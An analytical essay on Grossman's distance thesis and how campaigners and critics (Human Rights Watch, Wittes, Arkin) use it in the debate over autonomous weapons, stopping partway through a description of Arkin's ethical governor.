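# Grossman's distance thesis in the debate over autonomous weapons

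## Grossman's claim about distance and killing, and the evidence for it

The distance thesis is the claim that people find it psychologically easier to kill as their physical or emotional distance from the victim grows. Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, gave it its best-known form in *On Killing* (1995). The military historian Robert Engen noted in *Killing for Their Country* (2008) that the FBI Academy required its students to read *On Killing* and that West Point had put it on the curriculum. Grossman was trying to explain what restrains a person from killing in war. Newer weapons also raise the question of whether that restraint survives when the killer is thousands of miles away, or when no person makes the decision.

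With a remotely operated weapon, such as most armed drones, a distant person chooses and attacks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, by Bode and Huelss in E-International Relations, quotes a nearly identical 2016 definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited Grossman to argue that removing the soldier also removes the soldier's reluctance to kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers that it also removes the fear and rage that cause atrocities. How far the campaigners can rely on Grossman depends first on whether he was right about human soldiers.

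### What Grossman claimed

*On Killing* makes two claims that readers often confuse. The first is that there is "within most men an intense resistance to killing their fellow men", so strong that in most circumstances soldiers will die before they overcome it. The second, the distance thesis, is that distance weakens resistance to killing. The distance thesis requires some resistance to exist, but the resistance doesn't have to be as strong as Grossman thought. It doesn't have to be inborn either, since a reluctance learned from parents could also fade with distance.

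Grossman ranked kinds of killing by physical distance, in an account that the weblog Isegoria quotes at length. At the greatest distance, he found refusals to fire "extraordinarily rare" among the crews of high-altitude bombers and artillery. Soldiers who can engage an enemy at long or medium range, or with a hand grenade, also hold back much less often than soldiers who meet one face to face. He reported many incidents in which a man confronted an enemy at short range and did not shoot. At the closest range, he argued, soldiers almost never actually bayonet an enemy. He cited the historian John Keegan's figure that edged weapons caused less than one percent of wounds at the Somme, most of them in the back.

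That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Artillery and machine guns stopped most attackers at the Somme long before they came within reach of a bayonet, so bayonet wounds would have been rare even if the men had been willing to inflict them.

Emotional distance is whatever keeps a killer from seeing the victim as a fellow human. Grossman's general example is hiding the victim's face. He cited Israeli research in which captors were significantly more likely to kill hostages who wore hoods or blindfolds, and he noted that executioners traditionally hood the condemned or shoot them from behind. He then divided emotional distance into four kinds.

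- Cultural distance comes from racial and ethnic differences that let the killer dehumanize the victim. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is an example: radical Hutus called the neighbours they hacked to death cockroaches.
- Moral distance comes from an intense belief in one's own superiority or in a right to vengeance, which Grossman associated with civil wars.
- Social distance comes from a lifetime of treating a class of people as less than human. In a passage reposted as *Social Distance* (2012), Grossman contrasted noble officers, long used to wielding the power of life and death, with the serf who looked down his spear at another serf and had little wish to kill "his mirror image".
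- Mechanical distance comes from a screen, a thermal sight, a sniper's scope or some other device between killer and victim. Grossman compared the effect to the unreality of a Nintendo game.

Of the four kinds of distance, mechanical distance is the most relevant to the debate over drones and autonomous weapons, and the least straightforward. Grossman treated the device as a buffer that lets the killer deny the victim's humanity, but a sight also magnifies. A sniper with a good scope may see a face that a rifleman at the same range would not, and a drone's camera can follow one man for days. Whether a lens increases or reduces emotional distance must depend on what it shows and for how long, but Grossman's category covers both a blurred heat signature and a sharp portrait.

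Distance was only one of the forces that Grossman thought could overcome resistance. He set them out in a formula for the likelihood that a given person will kill in given circumstances, which the historian Heather Venable quotes in *Living with Killing* (2023):

(demands of authority) × (group absolution) × (total distance from victim) × (target attractiveness of victim) × (aggressive predisposition of killer)

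Demands of authority are the pressure from an officer's orders. Group absolution is the relief of sharing the guilt, as a gun crew does. The 2009 edition, excerpted in *On Killing by LtCol Dave Grossman, 2009, Excerpts* (2012), divides group absolution into factors that include the group's size, its legitimacy and how intensely it supports the kill. Total distance combines physical distance with the four kinds of emotional distance. Target attractiveness covers how much the killer dislikes the victim and stands to gain from the death, and predisposition covers the killer's temperament. Training also makes killing more likely. Grossman held that Western armies have learned to condition soldiers to kill face to face only since the Second World War. Daniel Paul O'Donnell (2024), an academic, gives the standard example on his blog: recruits now shoot at pop-up human-shaped targets instead of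 bullseyes.

Nobody can measure these factors, so the multiplication signs mostly mean that a strong factor can make up for a weak one. Because the factors act together, anyone testing the thesis will find it hard to isolate the effect of distance. An artillery crew is far from its victims, but it also works as a group, under orders, and without seeing anyone. If such crews rarely refuse to fire, distance is only one of several possible reasons.

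### Marshall's firing rates

Grossman relied mainly on S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War, for evidence that soldiers resist killing at all. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that in any body of American infantry in combat, no more than a fifth of the men, and generally as few as 15 percent, ever fired their weapons. Fredric Smoler called this assertion astonishing in *American Heritage* (1989). Elsewhere Marshall put the upper limit at 25 percent. He thought the normal man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man" and will not take life if he can turn away from the responsibility.

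Marshall later reported that 55 percent of infantrymen fired in Korea and over 90 percent in Vietnam. He and his supporters credited the rise to training changes the Army made after reading his work. Grossman adopted Marshall's figures and added one for the Falklands War of 1982. He described the rise from 15 percent in Normandy to 90 percent in the Falklands as a six-fold increase in combat effectiveness.

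If the later figures were right, they would weaken any case against distant weapons that relied on them, because they would mean that training had nearly eliminated the reluctance to fire at ordinary rifle range, without any added distance. The soldier whom a machine might replace would come from a force in which 90 percent already fire.

But there is little reason to trust any of the figures. Marshall said they came from group interviews he held with enlisted men soon after a fight. John Whiteclay Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, published the recollections of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several such sessions in Korea in 1953. Marshall would sit with about half a dozen men for an hour or two and ask what each had seen and done. He interviewed no officers or casualties, and took only a few cryptic notes. Brennan thought the method very good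 for reconstructing a battle, but remembered that firing came up only incidentally. When he asked whether the percentages in the book were supportable, Marshall assured him that they were, but Brennan could not recall a definite answer on whether anyone had tried to count. Chambers concluded that the ratio "was probably a guess", and that Marshall had wanted a dramatic number to support his argument.

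Roger Spiller, the Army historian who began the criticism of Marshall in 1988, had been blunter and called the ratio "an invention". He argued partly from Marshall's claim to have interviewed more than 600 rifle companies. By Marshall's own estimate of how long one interview took, that many would have kept him busy until well after the war ended, and he had stopped by then. Marshall also said he filled some 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few, and those contain no tallies of who fired.

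Some testimony supports Marshall. In a letter printed in *American Heritage*, a wartime colleague insisted that he and Marshall had discussed firing ratios from their first meeting. The colleague said he too believed that many American soldiers were not aggressive, but he left the statistics to Marshall.

Engen (2011) argues in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that even if Marshall did count the men who fired, and counted accurately, his numbers would not show a resistance to killing. Marshall met most companies once, so at best he learned who had fired in a single action. He could not know whether the same men held back every time or different men did so on different days, or why they did. A soldier may not fire because he is terrified or exhausted, because he sees no target, because he hopes the enemy will leave him alone if he does the same, or because an officer has told him to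 wait. Canadian training manuals of the period urged men to hold their fire because early shots waste ammunition and give away the position. Engen thinks this explains many of the cases in which soldiers did not fire.

Engen also found independent evidence in questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in within weeks of leaving combat in 1944 and 1945. He read 161 of them, according to Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), a review of his book on the subject. The officers commonly complained that their men fired too much, and none complained that they fired too little. British and Canadian weapons staffs, whose job was to find out how infantrymen used their rifles, studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and reported no widespread failure to fire. Marshall recalled in his memoirs that on Makin Island in 1943, his first assignment as a combat historian,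 he had watched nervous troops fire at anything that moved. He chose not to report it because he already believed that the problem was too little fire.

The Canadian forms are limited evidence, because officers wrote them and nobody was asked to count who fired. Engen himself also found some US Army reports that describe non-firing as a problem, so American companies may have differed from Canadian ones. But Marshall and Grossman presented the ratio as a fact about human beings, so it should also have appeared in the Canadian army, which fought the same enemy in the same theatre with similar weapons.

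Grossman replied to Engen in the *Canadian Military Journal* in 2009. By Engen's account, he cited the number and importance of the people who had believed Marshall, and treated the criticism as an academic attack on an old soldier who could no longer defend himself. Neither point supplies the missing data. A better defence is that Marshall may have been right by accident. O'Donnell notes that the editor of the 2000 edition of *Men Against Fire* more or less conceded that the figures have no factual basis, but maintained that they fit what others have observed. Venable similarly calls Marshall's scholarship heavily flawed but its spirit correct.

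Grossman also argued from biology that animals almost never fight their own kind to the death, and that humans share this inhibition. Engen, who says he is no biologist, easily found counterexamples. Jane Goodall watched one band of chimpanzees exterminate another between 1974 and 1977, and wolves and lions also kill their own kind. Grossman's fallback is that about two percent of people lack the resistance and do most of the face-to-face killing. He makes exceptions for people who act in groups, under orders or against a fleeing enemy, but these exceptions cover a large part of what happens in war.

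Engen, the most persistent critic of Grossman's resistance claim, accepts that people have some resistance to killing, but thinks it is ethical in origin, a product of reasoning and upbringing. He also called Grossman's work on physical distance "extremely insightful", and wished that Grossman would separate such material from the idea that humans cannot kill one another. His criticism therefore leaves the distance thesis in place, but with a weaker and more variable resistance to killing as its basis.

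### Whether distance weakens restraint

Researchers cannot run experiments in which people kill each other at different distances, so laboratory evidence on the distance thesis is necessarily indirect. The best known comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Grossman treated the barrier that Milgram placed between volunteer and victim as a model of physical distance in battle. Engen used the same studies against him. Of Milgram's subjects, 65 percent were willing to give what they believed was a lethal shock merely because a man in authority told them to, which is hard to reconcile with a resistance to killing that only a tiny minority can overcome.

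But Engen also reports that the share fell to 30 percent when the subject had to hold the victim down. Together, the two figures weaken the resistance claim and support the distance thesis, since most subjects continued to the end from behind a barrier, but fewer than half as many did so while holding the victim down. The comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, because holding a struggling man in place also takes effort and force. All the subjects were following orders, so the result shows how distance affects obedience to an order to harm, which may be the relevant case for soldiers.

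David Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, studied dehumanization by having people kill bugs in the laboratory. He chose this method because earlier research had linked dehumanization with violence but left unclear which caused which. Dehumanization is closer to Grossman's emotional distance than to physical distance, and willingness to kill a bug is limited evidence of willingness to kill a person.

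Evidence of restraint in war has to be separated from evidence of distress, because writers on this subject often offer one as proof of the other. Restraint comes before a killing, when a person holds fire, aims wide or refuses, while distress comes afterwards, as guilt, nightmares or post-traumatic stress. A man may bomb a city without hesitating and have nightmares about it for forty years. His nightmares are evidence that distance did not spare him distress, but they do not show whether it made the bombing easier.

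Grossman held that bomber crews could kill relatively easily and should suffer little trauma from it, since they were so far from the people they killed. Venable tested his five factors against the memoirs and medical records of American bomber crews over Europe, and her evidence against the claim about trauma is strong. In one group of 150 airmen who had finished their tours, most of them from bombers, 95 percent showed signs of operational fatigue, a third of them severe signs. One bombardier began to have nightmares after his bombs hit a city instead of the designated target, and felt considerable guilt when he later walked through a bombed town.

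Much of this suffering had little to do with killing, though. In one study, half of the typical gunner's close friends were dead, injured or missing in action. Shortly before D-Day, medical officers asked 350 bomber pilots whether they would return to the European theatre after 30 days' rest, and none said yes. Later that summer, 29 percent of the 650 fighter pilots who answered the same survey said yes. Fighter pilots often killed at closer range, so distance alone would predict that they would be less willing to return. Venable thinks they coped better because they could see that they were protecting other Americans. Differences in danger may also explain some of the gap, as may the calmer weeks in which the fighter pilots answered. Venable allows that Grossman might be right that airmen suffered less than soldiers from killing itself.

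The bomber evidence on restraint is thinner. The bombardier released the bombs alone, without the shared responsibility of a gun crew, and medical officers recorded that some bombardiers were psychologically unable to do it. One young man blacked out over the target on his second mission, and his navigator had to drop the bombs. Another missed his target by six miles and watched his bombs fall on farmhouses. His distress led him afterwards to avoid firing at the German fighters that were attacking his own aircraft. Charles Stevens, whose bombs failed to drop on his first two missions, wondered whether he had made mistakes on purpose to avoid killing.

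Venable reads the blackout as resistance to killing. But the medical officer who called such events common listed them with men who froze at the controls or tried to bail out, some without a parachute, which sounds like terror. She gives no rate of refusal to compare with Grossman's "extraordinarily rare". Her cases show that five miles of altitude did not remove restraint from everyone, though it may still have weakened it in most. Bert Stiles, a co-pilot who thought hard about the women and children below and still flew his tour, later wrote of the night before his first mission that "from way up high, it wouldn't mean a thing to me". He added that the more he thought about it, the uglier it seemed.

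Drone crews are much farther from their victims than any bombardier was, but they see them far better. Bode and Huelss, in their chapter on E-International Relations, accept that long surveillance and live pictures can create intimacy between operator and target, though they add that this is still different from living through combat. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argued more generally in *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*, a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog, that people can be geographically close but psychologically distant, or the reverse. The killers in Rwanda stood within arm's reach of people they no longer regarded as human, while drone operators who report post-traumatic stress experience events a continent away as close.

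The operators' distress again comes after the killing, and Leveringhaus gives no figures on how often crews decline to fire, so the drone cases are at most suggestive evidence about restraint. They do count against any version of the distance thesis that measures distance in miles. If the thesis holds for drones, it holds because of emotional distance, meaning what the operator sees and how he regards it.

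Leveringhaus contrasted the drone operator, who will see the target and the aftermath of the attack, with the person who programs an autonomous weapon, who will see neither. The programmer acts at the very start of a chain of events and the machine carries out the remaining steps, which Leveringhaus called causal distance. A general who orders an attack is also some way back in the chain, but he may watch his troops carry it out and need not feel remote from it. Leveringhaus worried chiefly that a long causal chain can make it hard to hold any one person responsible for a war crime. He added that causal distance makes it difficult to change one's mind about killing. A bombardier over Berlin could still decide in the last seconds not to release his bombs, whereas the programmer has made the decision before anyone is in view.

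## Human Rights Watch's case that human emotion protects civilians

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first major report on autonomous weapons by a campaigning organisation. They asked states to ban the development, production and use of what they called fully autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet built. Most of their case was legal. International humanitarian law requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and they argued that no robot could do either.

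The fifth chapter discusses protections for civilians other than the law and contains two arguments. The absence argument is that a machine has no compassion to keep it from killing. The distance argument is that unmanned weapons make force easier to choose by detaching people from the battlefield. Human Rights Watch offered both as reasons for the same ban, but the first is a prediction about how the machine will behave, and the second is about how the people who send it will behave.

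### The absence argument

The absence argument runs as follows.

1. Soldiers can identify with the people in front of them, and the compassion this produces sometimes stops them from killing.
2. A machine cannot identify with anyone, so it cannot feel compassion.
3. A machine will therefore kill in some situations where a soldier would have held back.

Human Rights Watch granted that emotion also does harm. Fear and rage can lead soldiers to attack civilians, while a robot has neither and can sacrifice itself without hesitation. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare, quoted the passage from the chapter in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012) before attacking it. In the passage, Human Rights Watch concedes that these points "have some merit" but calls human emotions "one of the best safeguards against killing civilians".

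The chapter's main example is a child who points a gun at a robot in a combat zone. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a human soldier might think of his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or advance by another route.

*Losing Humanity* elsewhere gives a similar example that makes a different point. A frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier understands what is happening, while a robot might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Better perception could correct that mistake. Better software for recognising civilians would not resolve the example of the child with a real gun, because the robot that shoots that child has made no mistake about the facts or, perhaps, the law. The soldier does better there only because he does more than the law demands.

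The example has a weakness, though, because a robot that holds fire risks only itself. An army could therefore forbid it to fire on children, or to fire in its own defence at all, which it could hardly ask of a soldier whose life was at risk. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), again written with the Harvard clinic, replies that programmers probably cannot reproduce the human inclination to avoid killing in all its "complexity and nuance". That is plausible for mercy in general, but a crude rule would be enough for the child with the gun, if the robot could recognise a child. An army might not want such a rule, since an enemy who learned of it could arm children.

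Human Rights Watch also applied its argument about machines' lack of compassion to repression. Even hardened troops may eventually turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, but robots would carry out the order, so the leader would no longer have to worry that his army might refuse. More accurate targeting would not solve this problem, because a weapon that more reliably kills the people its owner wants dead is more useful to a tyrant.

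A week after Human Rights Watch published its proposed ban, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) criticised it in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. In a later exchange on Lawfare with Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, they doubted that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, felt any need for sophisticated robots to wipe out civilians. They were right about Assad, but his case shows only that enough of his soldiers obeyed, and other rulers may have less obedient armies.

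This argument relies on a narrower reluctance than the one Grossman described. Soldiers who refuse to shoot their own people may be willing to shoot foreigners, as one would expect from his category of cultural distance.

### The distance argument

The distance argument needs other premises.

1. Unmanned weapons put physical and emotional distance between people and the battlefield, and they keep one's own soldiers out of danger.
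2. People choose force more readily when they feel detached from its effects and risk no casualties of their own.
3. Autonomous weapons would increase the detachment and reduce the risk further.
4. States that have autonomous weapons will therefore use force more often, and civilians in the war zone will bear more of the cost.

Total civilian deaths could rise even if the machines worked flawlessly. Suppose an army carries out ten attacks that kill four civilians each, a total of forty. It then acquires autonomous weapons that kill only two civilians per attack, but it attacks thirty times, and sixty civilians die.

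The second premise combines two mechanisms, and only one of them is Grossman's. P.W. Singer, a writer on military robotics whom the chapter cites, argued that drones had already lowered the threshold for war because leaders could use force without losing troops. His argument concerns the political consequences of military deaths. A president who orders an invasion is already thousands of miles from anyone who will die in it, so replacing the soldiers with robots doesn't change his distance from the victims.

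The other mechanism is psychological. Human Rights Watch noted that some drone operators compare their work to a video game, much as Grossman compared killing through a screen to Nintendo. But an autonomous weapon has no operator who watches the target and fires. If detachment makes killing with an autonomous weapon easier, it must affect the commander who orders the attack or the person who activates the weapon. Evidence about drone crews may not apply to either.

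There is little evidence about how drone warfare affects the willingness to kill. Nobody had empirically tested claims that it diminishes psychological barriers to killing, according to *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Judging weapons by their results

Wittes thought Human Rights Watch should care about which weapon harms fewer civilians, whether a person or a machine fires it. He argued that a total ban makes sense only if people protect civilians better than machines in every possible use. If robots did better in even a narrow set of cases, the ban would lead to civilian deaths that the technology could have prevented. He didn't claim to know that robots would do better, but he thought Human Rights Watch could not rule it out.

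Most of the examples in *Losing Humanity* come from counterinsurgency, where fighters hide among civilians. Wittes proposed easier cases, such as an underwater weapon that hunts enemy submarines. It could do so with almost no risk to civilians, because very few civilian submarines resemble military ones. A missile-defence system might protect a city better if it did not have to wait for a person. In a war between states, a robot might fire on uniformed soldiers advancing on a position. He linked to a video of a factory robot that sorts pills by colour faster and more accurately than any person, and asked whether a future robot might tell soldiers from civilians as well.

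The submarine is a much better example than the pills, because pills cannot surrender or be wounded. The law forbids attacking a soldier who has surrendered or been wounded, even though he is still in uniform, so a robot would need to recognise more than the uniform.

Anderson and Waxman shared Wittes's doubts about predicting technology decades ahead. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson also objected to the report's "remarkably self-confident" assertions that human empathy would outweigh human fear. The objection matters because the absence argument favours human soldiers only if compassion spares more civilians than fear and rage kill. Human Rights Watch gave examples of mercy but did not count how often it occurs, and neither did its critics.

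The absence of rage is not enough to prevent atrocity either. Renic and Schwarz (2023) point out in *Crimes of Dispassion* that systematic killing was part of some of the darkest episodes in history, although defenders of autonomous weapons now present dispassionate violence as a moral gain.

Human Rights Watch later responded to the uncertainty by calling for precaution, arguing that with so much at stake, states should not wait to find out what the technology can do. In 2018 it also argued that rules confining the weapons to certain places would not stop them from spreading to governments or groups with little regard for human life. This is a fair reply to Wittes's proposal to deploy automated weapons where they outperform people and not where they make things worse, because an owner who wants to kill civilians will not observe that limit.

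Human Rights Watch has since made some allowance for cases like Wittes's. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, and would regulate the rest. An interceptor that shoots down rockets could remain legal as long as people kept meaningful control of it, but Wittes's missile-defence system, which works better because nobody supervises it, might still be illegal.

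### What the reports took from Grossman

The fifth chapter of *Losing Humanity* does not cite Grossman, though he would have been an obvious authority for both arguments. Besides Singer, it relies on the security scholar Armin Krishnan, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and two writers on the ethics of war, Hugo Slim and Jonathan Glover.

Krishnan came closest to Grossman's view. In *Killer Robots* (2009), he called people's "natural inhibition" against killing one of the greatest restraints on cruelty in war, and said that "most people would rather die than kill somebody". Grossman had made nearly the same claim about soldiers fourteen years earlier. Krishnan may have got the idea from him, directly or indirectly, but the resemblance alone does not prove it.

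Human Rights Watch quoted *On Killing* directly in 2018 and put Krishnan's passage beside it in a footnote. It quoted Grossman again in 2025, with slightly different wording. The 2018 version refers to an intense resistance "within man", while the 2025 version has "within most men", which leaves room for the exceptions Grossman made. In their main text, both reports describe him only as a retired US Army Ranger who conducted extensive research on killing.

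The 2018 report presents Grossman's claim as an example of what empirical research demonstrates. This overstates the evidence, since he relied mainly on Marshall's firing rates, which were probably a guess. Human Rights Watch could have based its case on the weaker, learned reluctance that Engen accepts, since machines lack that too. But it also described the resistance as innate and instinctual, the part of Grossman's theory that Engen rejects.

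Both reports use Grossman's claim about resistance and leave out his claim about distance. He therefore supports only their absence argument, and the omitted claim would have weakened even that. On Grossman's account, distance and training have already overcome much of the resistance that the ban is meant to preserve. An army would lose very little of it by replacing an artillery crew with an autonomous weapon, and more by replacing checkpoint guards, who see people's faces. The absence argument also seems stronger for policing, which the 2025 report covers at length, because police officers usually meet people at close range and can talk to them.

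*Losing Humanity* acknowledges in its fifth chapter that armies try to train soldiers to kill coldly, almost as a robot would. But it argues that soldiers, whatever their training, "retain the possibility of emotionally identifying with civilians". This is a much weaker claim than the intense resistance to killing that Grossman described.

A better answer would distinguish a soldier's reluctance to shoot an armed enemy from his reluctance to shoot a civilian. French and Jack (2015), in *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, ask how an army can teach troops to kill without losing control of whom they kill, and they note that the vast majority of modern professional combat troops never commit atrocities. So training may remove most of a soldier's reluctance to shoot armed enemies but leave his reluctance to shoot civilians intact. Marshall's percentages, even if they were accurate, would not measure reluctance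 to shoot civilians. This distinction would defend the absence argument against the objection about training, but Human Rights Watch would then need evidence about restraint towards civilians in particular, which Grossman's general claim does not supply.

### From fewer deaths to human dignity

By 2018 Human Rights Watch was also making a case based on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which people stay protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule exists. This case did not depend on how many people autonomous weapons would kill. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies, and states have repeated it in many treaties since.

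Lawyers disagree about the clause's force. Some read it as a reminder that an act is not automatically permitted because no treaty forbids it. Others hold that humanity and public conscience are themselves legal standards, so a weapon that violates either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and treated humanity and public conscience as guides for interpreting unclear rules. Human Rights Watch did not have to settle the matter, because it wanted a new treaty and needed the clause only to oblige states to weigh moral objections. It cited the precedent of blinding lasers, which states banned pre-emptively in 1995 after critics had used the clause's language to argue against them.

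As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cited opinion polls and statements by experts and governments. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55 percent opposed the trend towards fully autonomous weapons, as did 73 percent of the active-duty military personnel among them. A 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found 56 percent opposed, though 60 percent of Indian respondents were in favour. Human Rights Watch cautioned that a question's wording can sway answers and that people may answer without much moral reflection.

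The principles of humanity matter more to the argument. Human Rights Watch derived from them duties to respect human life and human dignity. Christof Heyns, who had brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, expressed the difference between the two as a pair of questions: can a machine target properly, and, even if it can, should it hold the power of life and death over people? The dignity argument is an answer to the second question.

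1. Every person has inherent worth.
2. Whoever takes a life respects that worth only by understanding, before the killing, the value of the life and the significance of its loss.
3. A machine cannot understand either.
4. Killing by machine therefore violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch said that its concern about dignity would remain even if the systems made no errors. Wittes's comparison of error rates therefore cannot refute this argument. Human Rights Watch also moved the quotation from Grossman out of the discussion of life, where it had appeared in 2018, and into the chapter on dignity. The quotation fits badly there because resistance to killing is valuable because it saves lives, and the dignity argument is supposed to hold whether or not lives are saved.

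In the 2025 chapter, Human Rights Watch also returns to a form of distance, without citing Grossman for it. It objects that developers reduce future victims to data points while no killing is imminent. This is close to what Leveringhaus called causal distance, and it concerns people's conduct rather than the machine's.

The second premise is the hardest to defend, because much killing by humans fails to meet it. An artillery crew that shells a position several miles away knows nothing about the individuals there and does not weigh the worth of each. If the crew still respects their dignity, a general understanding of what a death means must be enough, and a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has that understanding too. Human Rights Watch quotes Heyns's reply that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. The commander could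 claim to have done so. Heyns also objected that a weapon programmed in advance cannot consider whether there is another way out once it meets its target. By then the commander may not know whom the weapon is about to strike, or when, and he can't act on any compassion he feels to spare them.

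## Ronald Arkin's case for weapons without fear or rage

Human Rights Watch conceded in 2012 that a robot would feel no fear or rage, but thought the loss of compassion mattered more. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came to the opposite conclusion. The US Army Research Office funded his work on software to keep armed robots within the law. He described the software in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and gave a shorter version of his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin claims that robots could eventually obey international humanitarian law better than human soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians, though he does not expect them ever to behave perfectly in war.

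### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Three of Arkin's six reasons concern the way soldiers behave under pressure.

- A robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is armed may shoot because waiting could cost him his life. A robot can wait, and its commander can afford to lose it.
- A robot feels no fear, anger or frustration, and has no wish for revenge.
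- A robot can watch everyone on the battlefield, including the soldiers on its own side, and report what they do. Arkin thinks its presence alone might prevent some crimes.

His other reasons concern information. Robots may one day have better sensors than people and combine reports from many sources faster. They also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

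Only some of these reasons favour autonomy. A drone operator in Nevada can also wait when he is unsure, because nobody is shooting at him, and an unarmed robot could report crimes just as well as an armed one. The absence of emotion does favour autonomy, because an operator can be angry at any distance. Arkin's case for autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones therefore depends mainly on emotion and on the speed and quality of the machine's judgement.

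Arkin cites Grossman and Marshall. He takes from Grossman a remark on atrocity, figures on psychiatric casualties, and the distance thesis. Campaigners treat the thesis as a reason to keep a person in charge, while Arkin fears that atrocities may get worse as weapons reach farther and concludes that "something must be done to restrain the technology itself".

Arkin uses Marshall's doubtful firing rate of 15 percent to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. He does not consider that the men who held fire might have been showing the mercy that Human Rights Watch wants to preserve. The figure also fits badly with the rest of his argument, because if most soldiers won't shoot at the enemy, it is not obvious that an army needs machines to restrain it.

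### The survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin's evidence about present-day soldiers comes from a US Army mental health team's survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. It was the fourth such survey of the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated civilians, meaning they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked someone, but the troops' attitudes alarmed Arkin more.

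| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Another 17 percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, which is the most useful finding for Arkin. Troops who had lost a teammate also reported more violations.

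In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) give separate figures for the 1,320 soldiers. Thirteen percent had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6 percent had hit or kicked a civilian. Warner and colleagues also found that 44 percent would report a comrade for killing or injuring a civilian, whereas Arkin's list implies 55 percent. Survey questions that soldiers left unanswered may explain the difference.

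Self-reports like these probably understate misconduct. Soldiers may fear punishment even when a survey is anonymous, and one who thought a kick was necessary would truthfully deny having kicked anyone unnecessarily. However, officials told HuffPost that they had chosen the units most exposed to combat, so the figures are not typical of the whole force.

A more serious limitation for Arkin's purpose is that the reported questions about soldiers' own conduct cover insults, damage and blows, but not killing. The soldiers' attitudes also don't show what they did. Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, said of the troops who would allow torture that "they're not acting on those thoughts", but a survey of opinions could not establish that.

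The link with anger is a correlation, and combat may cause both the anger and the mistreatment. Warner and colleagues found this pattern for post-traumatic stress disorder, which no longer predicted mistreatment of civilians once they adjusted for how much combat a soldier had seen. They did not test anger in the same way. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, likewise said that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to ethical violations. According to the report, soldiers more probably felt guilt or depression about things they had already done.

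Arkin also thinks it unrealistic to expect normal people, even when trained, to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle. Warner and colleagues have evidence against this. In the winter of 2007–08, the leaders of a brigade of about 3,500 in Iraq held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their troops, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for killing or injuring a civilian rose from 41.6 to 64.4 percent. The share who reported hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

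There was no control group, and some soldiers may just have learned which answers their officers wanted. But if even part of the improvement was real, the 2006 survey is too low a standard for judging robots, which should have to do better than well-trained soldiers.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's main technical proposal is the ethical governor, a software component that blocks an attack unless it passes legal and proportionality checks. He named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain that the governor considers an attack only if there is a military need for it, and only after people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility. It then makes four checks.

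1. **Identification.** The robot must be certain enough of what the target is. If it isn't, it can move or look again to improve its estimate.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the situation with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when to fire. A single match blocks the attack.
3. **Orders.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. If none does, the robot holds fire, even though the attack would be legal.
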